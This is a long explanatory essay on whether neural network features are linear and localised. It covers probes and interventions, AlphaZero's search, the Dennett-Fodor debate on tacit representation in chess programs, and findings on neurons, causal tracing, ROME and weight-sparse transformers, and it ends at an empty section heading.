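# Are neural network features linear and localised, and can they explain systems that search?

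## What it means for a feature to be linear or localised

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by looking for *features*, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "White has both bishops", that the network may represent somewhere in its layers. Roughly, a feature is linear if a fixed weighted sum of a layer's numbers represents it, and localised if it has its own place in the layer.

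### Activations, units and directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called its *activation*. Each number is the value of one *unit*, or neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but suppose a layer has only two. If the first has the value 3 and the second has the value 1 for some sentence, the layer's activation is h = (3, 1).

A *direction* is a fixed set of weights for combining the units. With the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), the reading, written w·h, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. On graph paper, h is a point three squares across and one up, w is an arrow of length 1, and 2.6 is how far the point lies in the arrow's direction. A single unit is also a direction, since the weights (1, 0) give the first unit's value. A search over directions therefore covers every unit and every mixture of units.

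Whether single units deserve special attention depends on where they are in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts two places in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some layers apply an operation to each unit separately, such as turning every negative number into zero, which makes single units natural places for features. The "residual stream", a running total that the layers read from and add to, has no such operation. One could rotate its coordinate system, adjust the surrounding arithmetic to match, and get the same outputs, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with a unit.

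Researchers often use the word "feature" for both a property and the direction that represents it in a network. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) avoids this confusion by calling the direction an "atom". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. Under this definition, researchers need an experiment to find out whether a direction represents a given feature.

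### Readable, one-dimensional, or in a unit of its own

The claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers disagree on what it means. Writers tend to conflate at least three claims: that the feature can be read from the activation with a weighted sum, that it varies along a single dimension, and that a single unit represents only that feature.

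A feature can be linearly readable without being localised in a single unit or lying along one dimension. Suppose that a layer with two units represents the season in which a story takes place, with spring at (1, 1), summer at (−1, 1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (1, −1). A weighted sum of the units can pick out each season. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives 2 for winter, 0 for spring and autumn, and −2 for summer, so any threshold between 0 and 2 separates winter from the rest. Similar sums work for the other three. But neither unit identifies a season by itself, because the first is 1 in both spring and winter, and the second is 1 in both spring and summer. The season doesn't lie along one dimension either. Its four values form a loop, and projecting them onto any single direction makes some seasons either coincide or fall between others, where no single threshold can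 isolate them.

The confusion goes back to the definition that made the hypothesis popular. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who helped develop that definition, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" only for the second idea, meaning that features combine by addition and that a feature present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction. The seasons could be linear in this sense, with a bleaker winter at (2, −2). Olah also points out that a property chosen in advance, such as winter, has a direction even when it is part of a multidimensional feature. Finding directions is therefore weak evidence that features are one-dimensional.

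Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish *linear representation*, in which the activation is a sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength, from *linear accessibility*, in which a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the strength. They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", in two units. To add numbers to their example, suppose "cat" contributes the vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 then produces the activation (5, 3). Measuring along the cat vector gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" contributes the other 3. The weights (1, −1) cancel any contribution from "happy" and give the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2. So the vector that writes a feature into the activation can differ from the weights that read it out. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be almost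 perpendicular, but that they must line up if both have lengths close to 1.

### Probes: is the information there?

Researchers test these claims in two main ways. The first is a *probe*, which tests whether an activation contains information about a property. The researcher runs a trained network on many labelled inputs, records the activation h at one layer for each input, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the label. For a yes-or-no property, a result above zero counts as a yes. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and scores the probe on inputs not used in the fitting.

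*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) shows the method in practice. The team fitted probes to AlphaZero's chess network for properties as simple as whether the player to move has both bishops. They trained each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from a database of human games. A probe's score means little by itself, because some properties are easy to predict from the board alone, so the team also fitted probes to the raw input, to a network with random weights and to random labels. A higher score than these baselines shows that training has made the property easier to predict from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

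A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a probe with several layers could work out the property from related information, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the network. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, if no weighted sum can extract it.

A linear probe can score very well even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Lee and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis about how a representation forms from the hypothesis about how it is used, and argue that papers on linear representation often conflate the two.

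In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can detect a property that a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs for training, so that tense could not help with the answer. Then they probed the trained networks for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on one typical network, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 82.9% on a matching network trained on the same amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses. The probe's accuracy therefore did not distinguish a network that might have needed tense from one that had no use for it.

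Much of the surplus information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. This strengthens the warning, because modern language models also carry a lot of information from general training into each task.

### Interventions: does the network use it?

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. This is called an *intervention*, and it comes in several forms.

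*Ablation* removes part of an activation. The simplest version sets a unit to zero. Ablating a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it. In the earlier example, h = (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6 along w = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.6 × w leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero along w and is unchanged in the perpendicular direction. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned ablation into a test for probes. It removes the probed property from the activation, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the network does at its main task.

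A researcher can also add a direction. Adding 2w to h gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading from 2.6 to 4.6. If w carries politeness, the text the network writes next should become more polite. *Patching* uses two inputs, one with the property and one without. The researcher records an activation, or only the part of it along w, while the network processes the first input, then inserts it at the same point while the network processes the second. If the output shifts towards the property, the inserted part carried information that the network uses.

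None of these is decisive alone. Barez and colleagues point out that an ablation with no effect does not prove that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. Ablation can also remove neighbouring information or leave some of the target behind. A direction that steers the output may be only one of several structures that carry the feature.

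It is a mistake to treat a probe's weights and an intervention's vector as the same thing because both are lists of numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two behave differently when units are rescaled. Suppose we double every value of the first unit and halve the weights that read from it, so that the network's output stays the same. A vector added to the activation then needs its first entry doubled to have the same effect, while a probe needs its first weight halved to give the same reading. The angle between the vector and the probe's weights therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which evidence can support or undermine separately.

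Recent experiments find that language models don't always use the information that probes can detect in them, though the extent varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent which category a word belongs to. Probing worked in all four, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. In two of Meta's Llama models, changing the directions that represent category also moderately changed the models' word predictions. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, probe accuracy was often reasonable too, but changing the directions had little effect. Intervention was therefore still needed to test whether a model used the directions.

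*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined one probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the probe into smaller features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It then ranked those features by how much they mattered to the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore combines some features that the model uses with many that it hardly uses.

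### A network joined to a tree search

Probes and interventions both examine the inside of a network, but some AI systems have other parts too. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at what to play. The *value* estimates how the game will end.

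A separate procedure, a *tree search*, uses the network to explore what might happen next. On each pass it starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the policy rates highly, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the program calls the network for a policy and a value there. It then carries the value back along the line, updating the average for every move and adding one to each move's *visit count*. After many passes the search stops. In a serious game, the program then plays the move with the most visits.

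The search can overrule the network's first guess. Suppose the policy gives 50% to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet rook move. Early passes mostly follow the capture, but the positions a few moves later get low values, so later passes shift towards the rook move. After 800 passes the capture has 150 visits and the rook move has 600, so AlphaZero plays the rook move. The preference for that move formed outside the network, in a table of counts and averages built from hundreds of separate evaluations of different positions.

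McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied only the network, and they note that its preferred move is not necessarily the one AlphaZero will play after searching. Training pushes the policy towards the results of past searches, so the network does learn some of what the search discovers. But for any particular move, a probe on the network's activation for the current position reads a state computed before the search has compared any moves.

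There are two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Are all of a network's features linear and localised, as much interpretability research has assumed? If they were, would a complete list of them explain the choices of a system that also searches?

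## Chess programs and unstated knowledge: a debate of the 1970s and 1980s

Philosophers argued over a version of the second question long before AlphaZero, using hand-written chess programs. In *Brainstorms*, a collection finished in 1978, Dennett (1981) recalls the designer of one such program criticizing a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to an opponent because less valuable pieces can attack a queen that comes out early, and the designer added that one could usually count on chasing it around the board. Dennett noted that the rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

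Lewis Smith's 2024 essay revived the example for neural networks, but Dennett's own target was a theory of the human mind.

### Beliefs as sentences in the head

The theory came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) Dennett was reviewing. It concerns "propositional attitudes", states such as believing or wanting whose content a sentence can express. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) quotes Fodor's central claim that having such an attitude means standing in a computational relation to an internal representation. On this view, a person who believes that snow is white has a formula with that meaning in her head. The formula belongs to an inner code, and the brain operates on it roughly as a computer operates on stored symbols. Fodor therefore claims that every belief needs a *token*, the philosophical term for a physical instance of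 a formula.

Fodor defended this view by arguing that people cannot work out what would follow from each of their options without a way of representing those options. He also held that learning a concept means testing guesses about it, and that these guesses have to be formulated in some system of representation. As evidence, he cited experiments in which two logically equivalent tasks differ in difficulty. For example, people find it easier to take the spades out of a deck of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades. Dennett accepted that such results show something in the head working rather like a representation, and he allowed that thought might turn out to be impossible without representations in the brain. But he rejected the claim that people must explicitly represent everything they believe.

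One of his counterexamples is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Most people have believed this for years without ever thinking about it, and it is hard to believe that they each formed a sentence about it in childhood. Fodor could answer that they would produce the sentence if somebody asked. But then having the belief depends partly on what a person would do in certain circumstances, and Fodor had ridiculed accounts that explain belief by such dispositions.

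Dennett also imagines a woman, Mary, who believes something, and a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes match Mary's perfectly. A second robot, Sally, has a program that does the same thing as Ruth's but reaches its results by different computations. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, but anyone who attributes Mary's beliefs to Sally will predict Sally's actions just as well, and Dennett concludes that Sally has those beliefs. A follower of Fodor need not agree, because Dennett assumes that successful prediction is enough for belief.

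The queen example is harder to answer than the zebra example. A person can produce the sentence about overcoats on request, but nothing suggests that the rival program could ever have produced one about its queen. Dennett argues that a part of a system represents something because of its function in the whole. Function does limit structure, since a brain as uniform as jelly could not think, but the structure need not mirror the sentences people use to describe it. Even if hamsters' choices turned out to fit probability theory, Dennett would not expect to find its formulas in their heads.

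### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett drew finer distinctions in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), which *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000), a philosophical paper on the dispute, describes and criticises. Information is *explicit* in a system if the right place in the system holds a physical object that has an interpretation, such as a string of symbols, and the system has a mechanism for reading that object. For example, the positions of the pieces are explicit in a chess program that reads them from a table when it calculates moves.

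Information is *implicit* if it follows logically from something explicit. A table of the pieces, together with the rules of chess, may imply that White can force a win in forty moves. The program might never find the win, so Dennett uses a separate term, *potentially explicit*, for what a system can derive from what it stores.

*Tacit* information helps to explain what a system does, although the system neither stores it nor stores anything that implies it. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without consulting any statement of them, because its designers arranged the circuits to give the right answers. Dennett also describes a lift that switches between one routine for working days and another for nights and weekends. While it runs the first routine, it behaves appropriately for a working day without any symbol for "working day". The rival program's attitude to its queen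 would have to be tacit too. Chandler complains that Dennett gives assorted examples of the tacit instead of a systematic account, and Dennett himself called his definition impressionistic.

He did argue that every system needs something tacit, and he credited the argument to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If every skilled act depended on consulting an explicit rule, nobody could ever act. Applying a rule is itself a skilled act, since one has to pick a suitable rule, understand it and see how it bears on the case at hand. Applying the first rule would therefore depend on consulting a second, applying the second on consulting a third, and so on without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, draws the usual conclusion that acting on an inner representation ultimately requires an ability simply to do things. Making the rules unconscious does not help if someone or something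 still has to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* contrasts this with a harmless sense of "tacit", in which training has left a person able to act correctly without rehearsing the lessons.

Computers show how the regress can end. A stored instruction to add two numbers needs no inner reader to understand it, because the circuitry carries it out. Dennett thought this one of the most promising ideas ever to reach philosophy, and he agreed that Fodor could use it as well. The regress argument therefore shows only that some layer of any system must act without looking up a rule, not which pieces of knowledge belong to that layer. A chess program could store an explicit rule about queens and rely on tacit machinery to apply it, and we would have to examine the program to find out whether it does.

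### How a program might come to move its queen early

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how a program might acquire the habit that Dennett described. He began by separating a program's text from what the system builds while it runs. Suppose the text never mentions early queen moves, but contains an instruction to set a goal, in certain circumstances, of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. If those circumstances usually arise near the start of a game, when that piece is the queen, then the running system will construct the goal "deploy the queen". There is then an explicit representation after all, and someone who read only the text would miss it. (AlphaZero's visit counts, too, exist only while it searches.)

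Cummins suspected that the real program was like this, which would make the case "boring". Nothing in Dennett's story suggests that anybody inspected the program's memory during a game, so the story is weak evidence about an actual machine. Cummins kept the example by stipulating that his imaginary program, CHESS, never constructs or uses a representation meaning "deploy the queen". He then described three ways the information could still be present.

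Cummins's first example is of knowledge implicit in a program's flow of control. The program looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be in order. No symbol in memory records this, and none is needed, because the program could not have reached that instruction otherwise.

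CHESS could come to favour its queen in a similar way. Suppose its programmer wants to hold the queen back, and so has the program consider the lowest-rated pieces first, moving on to higher ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Suppose also that the program gives aggressive moves higher scores, which suits the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves by minor pieces are aggressive, so they score badly and the program soon reaches the queen, in effect assuming that no other move is aggressive enough. The rule meant to hold the queen back therefore leads the program to favour it.

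**In the environment.** Directions to a house might consist of two left turns, a right turn and an instruction to stop opposite a blue station wagon. Nobody could work out the address from these words without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. The information about the house's location is partly in the directions and partly in the streets. If the station wagon moves, the same directions lead somewhere else.

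For CHESS, the opponent plays the role of the streets. The program might have some rather poor tactics for gaining early control of the centre. Strong opponents exploit them in similar ways, until only the queen can protect CHESS's knights. CHESS then brings the queen out, although none of these tactics concerns the queen. Cummins remarks that bringing it out is really the opponent's goal, though the flaw is in the program.

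A system may have knowledge in the form of a rule that it executes but does not represent. A novice with a dead appliance may remember that appliances don't start when unplugged and reason that she should check the plug, whereas an expert just checks it. Cummins insists that storing the expert's rule in memory for a program to consult is quite different from making the rule one of the program's own instructions.

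In this version, CHESS contains the instruction "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". The programmer evidently believed that this was good chess. CHESS represents the position and the fact that the game has just begun, and it can use both in its reasoning. But it does not represent the instruction. It cannot use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it, and Cummins considers both abilities necessary for belief. If CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, a file does contain the instruction, but the underlying software that runs CHESS reads that file, and CHESS does not. One could also build the same program directly into circuits, with no file.

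The three versions would play alike in many games but respond differently to changes. Giving less weight to aggression should remove the habit from the first. The second should show the habit only against opponents good enough to exploit its tactics. Deleting one line would remove it from the third. So "it thinks it should get its queen out early" may predict the play of all three equally well, but it doesn't explain why they play that way. The mechanism matters to anyone who wants to repair the program or know how it will play against someone new.

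### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by restricting what his own theory required. He conceded, as Chandler explains, that people can correctly attribute beliefs that exist only as dispositions, such as the one about zebras, but he denied that such beliefs explain behaviour. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that a content needs a token when it is an active cause in a mental process. The positions that a chess program calculates with must therefore have tokens, but the rules that take it from one step to the next may be built in. If the program never uses the thought about its queen as a step in choosing a move, Fodor's theory does not require a token of that thought, and Dennett's example does not refute the theory.

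Fodor compared this to the history of the word "water". People once applied the word to all sorts of liquid, and then chemists found that H₂O was responsible for the properties people cared about. Pure H₂O became the core case, and less pure samples counted as water only through their relation to it. In the same way, Fodor took beliefs with tokens to be the core cases and expected science to use them to explain behaviour.

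This is a good defence, but it greatly narrows the theory. Dennett attacked a theory about all beliefs, and the zebras are a real difficulty for it. The revised theory covers only the contents that a process actively uses. A complete list of a program's tokens could then satisfy Fodor and still omit a true and useful fact about how the program plays.

The two sides still disagreed about whether such a fact explains anything. Fodor doubted that an attribution could explain behaviour unless it picked out an inner cause. Chandler traces this doubt to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 challenge: if reasons are not causes, what connects them to the actions they are supposed to explain? Cummins offers a partial answer. In his first two versions of CHESS, the early queen moves have a full causal explanation, but no single part of it is about bringing out the queen early. The sentence about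 the queen sums up what the parts do together. This supports both Dennett's claim that the sentence can be true without a token and Fodor's claim that something else causes the moves.

### Whether tacit representation is representation

A reader who accepts all this may still wonder why Dennett called the tacit kind "representation", a term Cummins would not use for it. Cummins says that if CHESS merely executes an instruction, it represents that instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled then stretch". He prefers the term "inexplicit information", and he thinks it wrong to say that such a system believes, knows or thinks what its instructions contain. Fodor similarly worried that if conforming to a rule were enough to represent it, planets would represent Kepler's laws, because their orbits conform to them.

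Chandler tries to exclude the planets by appealing to function. A calculator can perform its function only if the rules of arithmetic hold, so one can say that it tacitly believes them, whereas a planet has no function. Chandler also suggests that the chess program has a tacit desire to bring out its queen, because its design has the function of producing that outcome. This does not fit the example he takes from Cummins, in which the early queen moves are an accidental result of a scoring routine meant for later in the game. If tacit desires depend on function, this accidental habit is not a tacit desire, however reliably it predicts the program's moves.

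In his 1991 essay, Dennett traced the deeper disagreement to what gives a state its content. He had always held that content depends on function. Fodor wanted it to rest on a causal link between a representation and the property it stands for, whatever the representation's role in the system. They disagreed even about a frog's visual system. Fodor pointed out that it can be described as detecting flies or as detecting small dark things, and that evolution does not decide between the descriptions. Dennett agreed, but denied that any further fact does. If Dennett is right, an engineer with full access to the rival program could discover which mechanism made it bring out its queen, but there might be nothing more to discover about whether it really "thought" it should.

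## Does one neuron hold one feature? Findings since the 2010s

Dennett and Fodor argued about programs in which a programmer had given each part its job. Nobody assigns jobs to the units of a trained neural network, so researchers had to decide where to start looking for what the network represents. The simplest guess was that each unit stands for one thing.

Barez and colleagues trace a rival idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread a concept over many units. The two ideas are partly compatible. In Hinton's own networks, a concept was a pattern across several neurons, but single neurons encoded recognisable features of it.

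### Neurons with a recognisable meaning

*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a famous early case. A large network trained on unlabelled random frames from YouTube videos developed neurons that detected faces, human bodies and cat faces. The detectors still worked when the size changed or the head was turned away from the camera. A few years later, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

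The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether the text was favourable. Classifying film reviews by whether this unit's final value was above or below a threshold gave 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88%.

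They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated new text. Holding it at 1 produced favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, though some of these still contained a kind sentence. So the information was localised in this unit, and the network used it when generating text. But this is one unit out of 4,096, in a network trained only on product reviews, where few things matter more than whether the buyer was pleased.

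### Are single units better than random mixtures?

Researchers usually interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single units and then for random directions in activation space. In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction shared something just as recognisable, such as a loop at the lower left. They found a similar result in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to individual units.

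But they judged this by eye, and people can find a common theme in almost any ten pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. The team gathered images in which people had marked the pixels showing each of nearly 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels or the colour red. For each unit, they found the image regions where its value was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the marked regions. The unit's score for a concept was the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but the team found that the ranking of networks stayed stable at other thresholds.

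They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network lost no ability to classify images. The new axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the old ones, whereas they should have matched about as many if all directions were equally meaningful. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, found a significant drop in a second network too.

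The two experiments can be reconciled. The top images for a random direction may well have something in common, but it is less likely to be a concept on a list that people drew up. Bau and colleagues showed that single units in this layer were much more likely to match such concepts than random mixtures were, but they did not show that each unit has only one meaning.

### Neurons with several meanings

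Many neurons hold more than one feature. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used optimisation to produce images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. For one hidden neuron, the result was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the optimisation started.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave both the best case for understandable neurons and a clear example against. They spent thousands of hours inspecting neurons in InceptionV1, another image classifier, and reported that the typical neuron was understandable. Their most thorough evidence concerned neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. As they rotated an image, one of these neurons gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set the weights by hand, based on their account of how these neurons work, and got largely the same behaviour.

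The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team checked whether these shared a subtle property, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Such neurons, which researchers call *polysemantic*, make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

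Neurons in language models seem less likely to hold a single feature. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, less than 2%. GPT-4 may have missed simple explanations for some of the others. But the essay also cites a 2020 study by Mor Geva and others that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Polysemantic neurons are a main reason researchers came to prefer directions to neurons, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out.

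### Why some axes are special

Training can line features up with units in layers that operate on each unit separately. The result of such an operation depends on which axes it uses. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the operation leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns the original (1, −1). A network can therefore block one feature and let another through most cleanly if each feature has its own unit.

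Researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning only that its axes are not arbitrary. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is also in such a layer, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

A transformer's residual stream has no operation of this sort, so in theory its axes should be no more special than any other directions, but in practice they are. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed this discrepancy to Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. They confidently ruled out two other possible causes, the rounding of numbers in the computer and a step that rescales activations between layers.

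Adam scales each weight's updates according to that weight's recent history, so it treats each coordinate separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up by other researchers, describes a test in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent produces the same network as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The special axes of the residual stream therefore seem to be a side effect of training, so their existence is no reason to expect each one to hold a readable feature.

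### Tracing a fact to a layer

Knowledge might be localised even if no single neuron holds it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of patching with three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activation at one word and one layer, then measure how much of the lost probability returns.

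Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the end of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Attention layers move information between words, while MLP layers process each word's activation separately and contain the neurons discussed above. When the team tested the two kinds of layer separately at the end of the subject's name, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng's team therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject once the model has read its name.

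To test this, they used a method called ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table that maps a pattern across the layer's neurons (the key) to the layer's output (the value). Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are two neurons, and that their activations are (2, 1) for the Space Needle and (1, 2) for the Eiffel Tower. Raising the first neuron's outgoing weight by 2 and lowering the second's by 1 changes the output for the Space Needle by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the output for the Eiffel Tower by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The edit changes only the fact about the Space Needle, even though both neurons are active for both landmarks.

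The team tried 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the model then preferred the new answer, both for the statement itself and for rephrasings, and how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer given | New answer when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
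| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The method that selected individual neurons to edit did barely better than no edit. If these facts are localised, they are localised to a layer and a pattern across its neurons. ROME also worked best when it edited roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

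In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. The team then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

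ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to explain. But the study also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much for tracing to explain, but it never explained more than a further 3.2%.

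The result undermines the common argument that a successful edit in some place proves the knowledge was there. It does not refute the tracing itself, since restoring the activations did bring back the right answer, and tracing helped identify the MLP layers and the end of the subject's name as important. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

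### Training a network to keep features apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed how a network is built instead of looking for features elsewhere in ordinary networks. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Having so few connections makes it harder for a network to spread a concept over many neurons.

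The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either type, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

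Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply lists are nested. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on such lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the explanation seems to apply beyond the sparse model.

The separation was incomplete. Only some parts of the quotation circuit kept a single meaning across all the training data, and in harder tasks the model still spread concepts over several neurons that also had other roles. Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability, and the team had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method ever to produce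 a leading model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach to single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. One neuron can evidently hold one feature when training encourages this strongly enough, but that is weak evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

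### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

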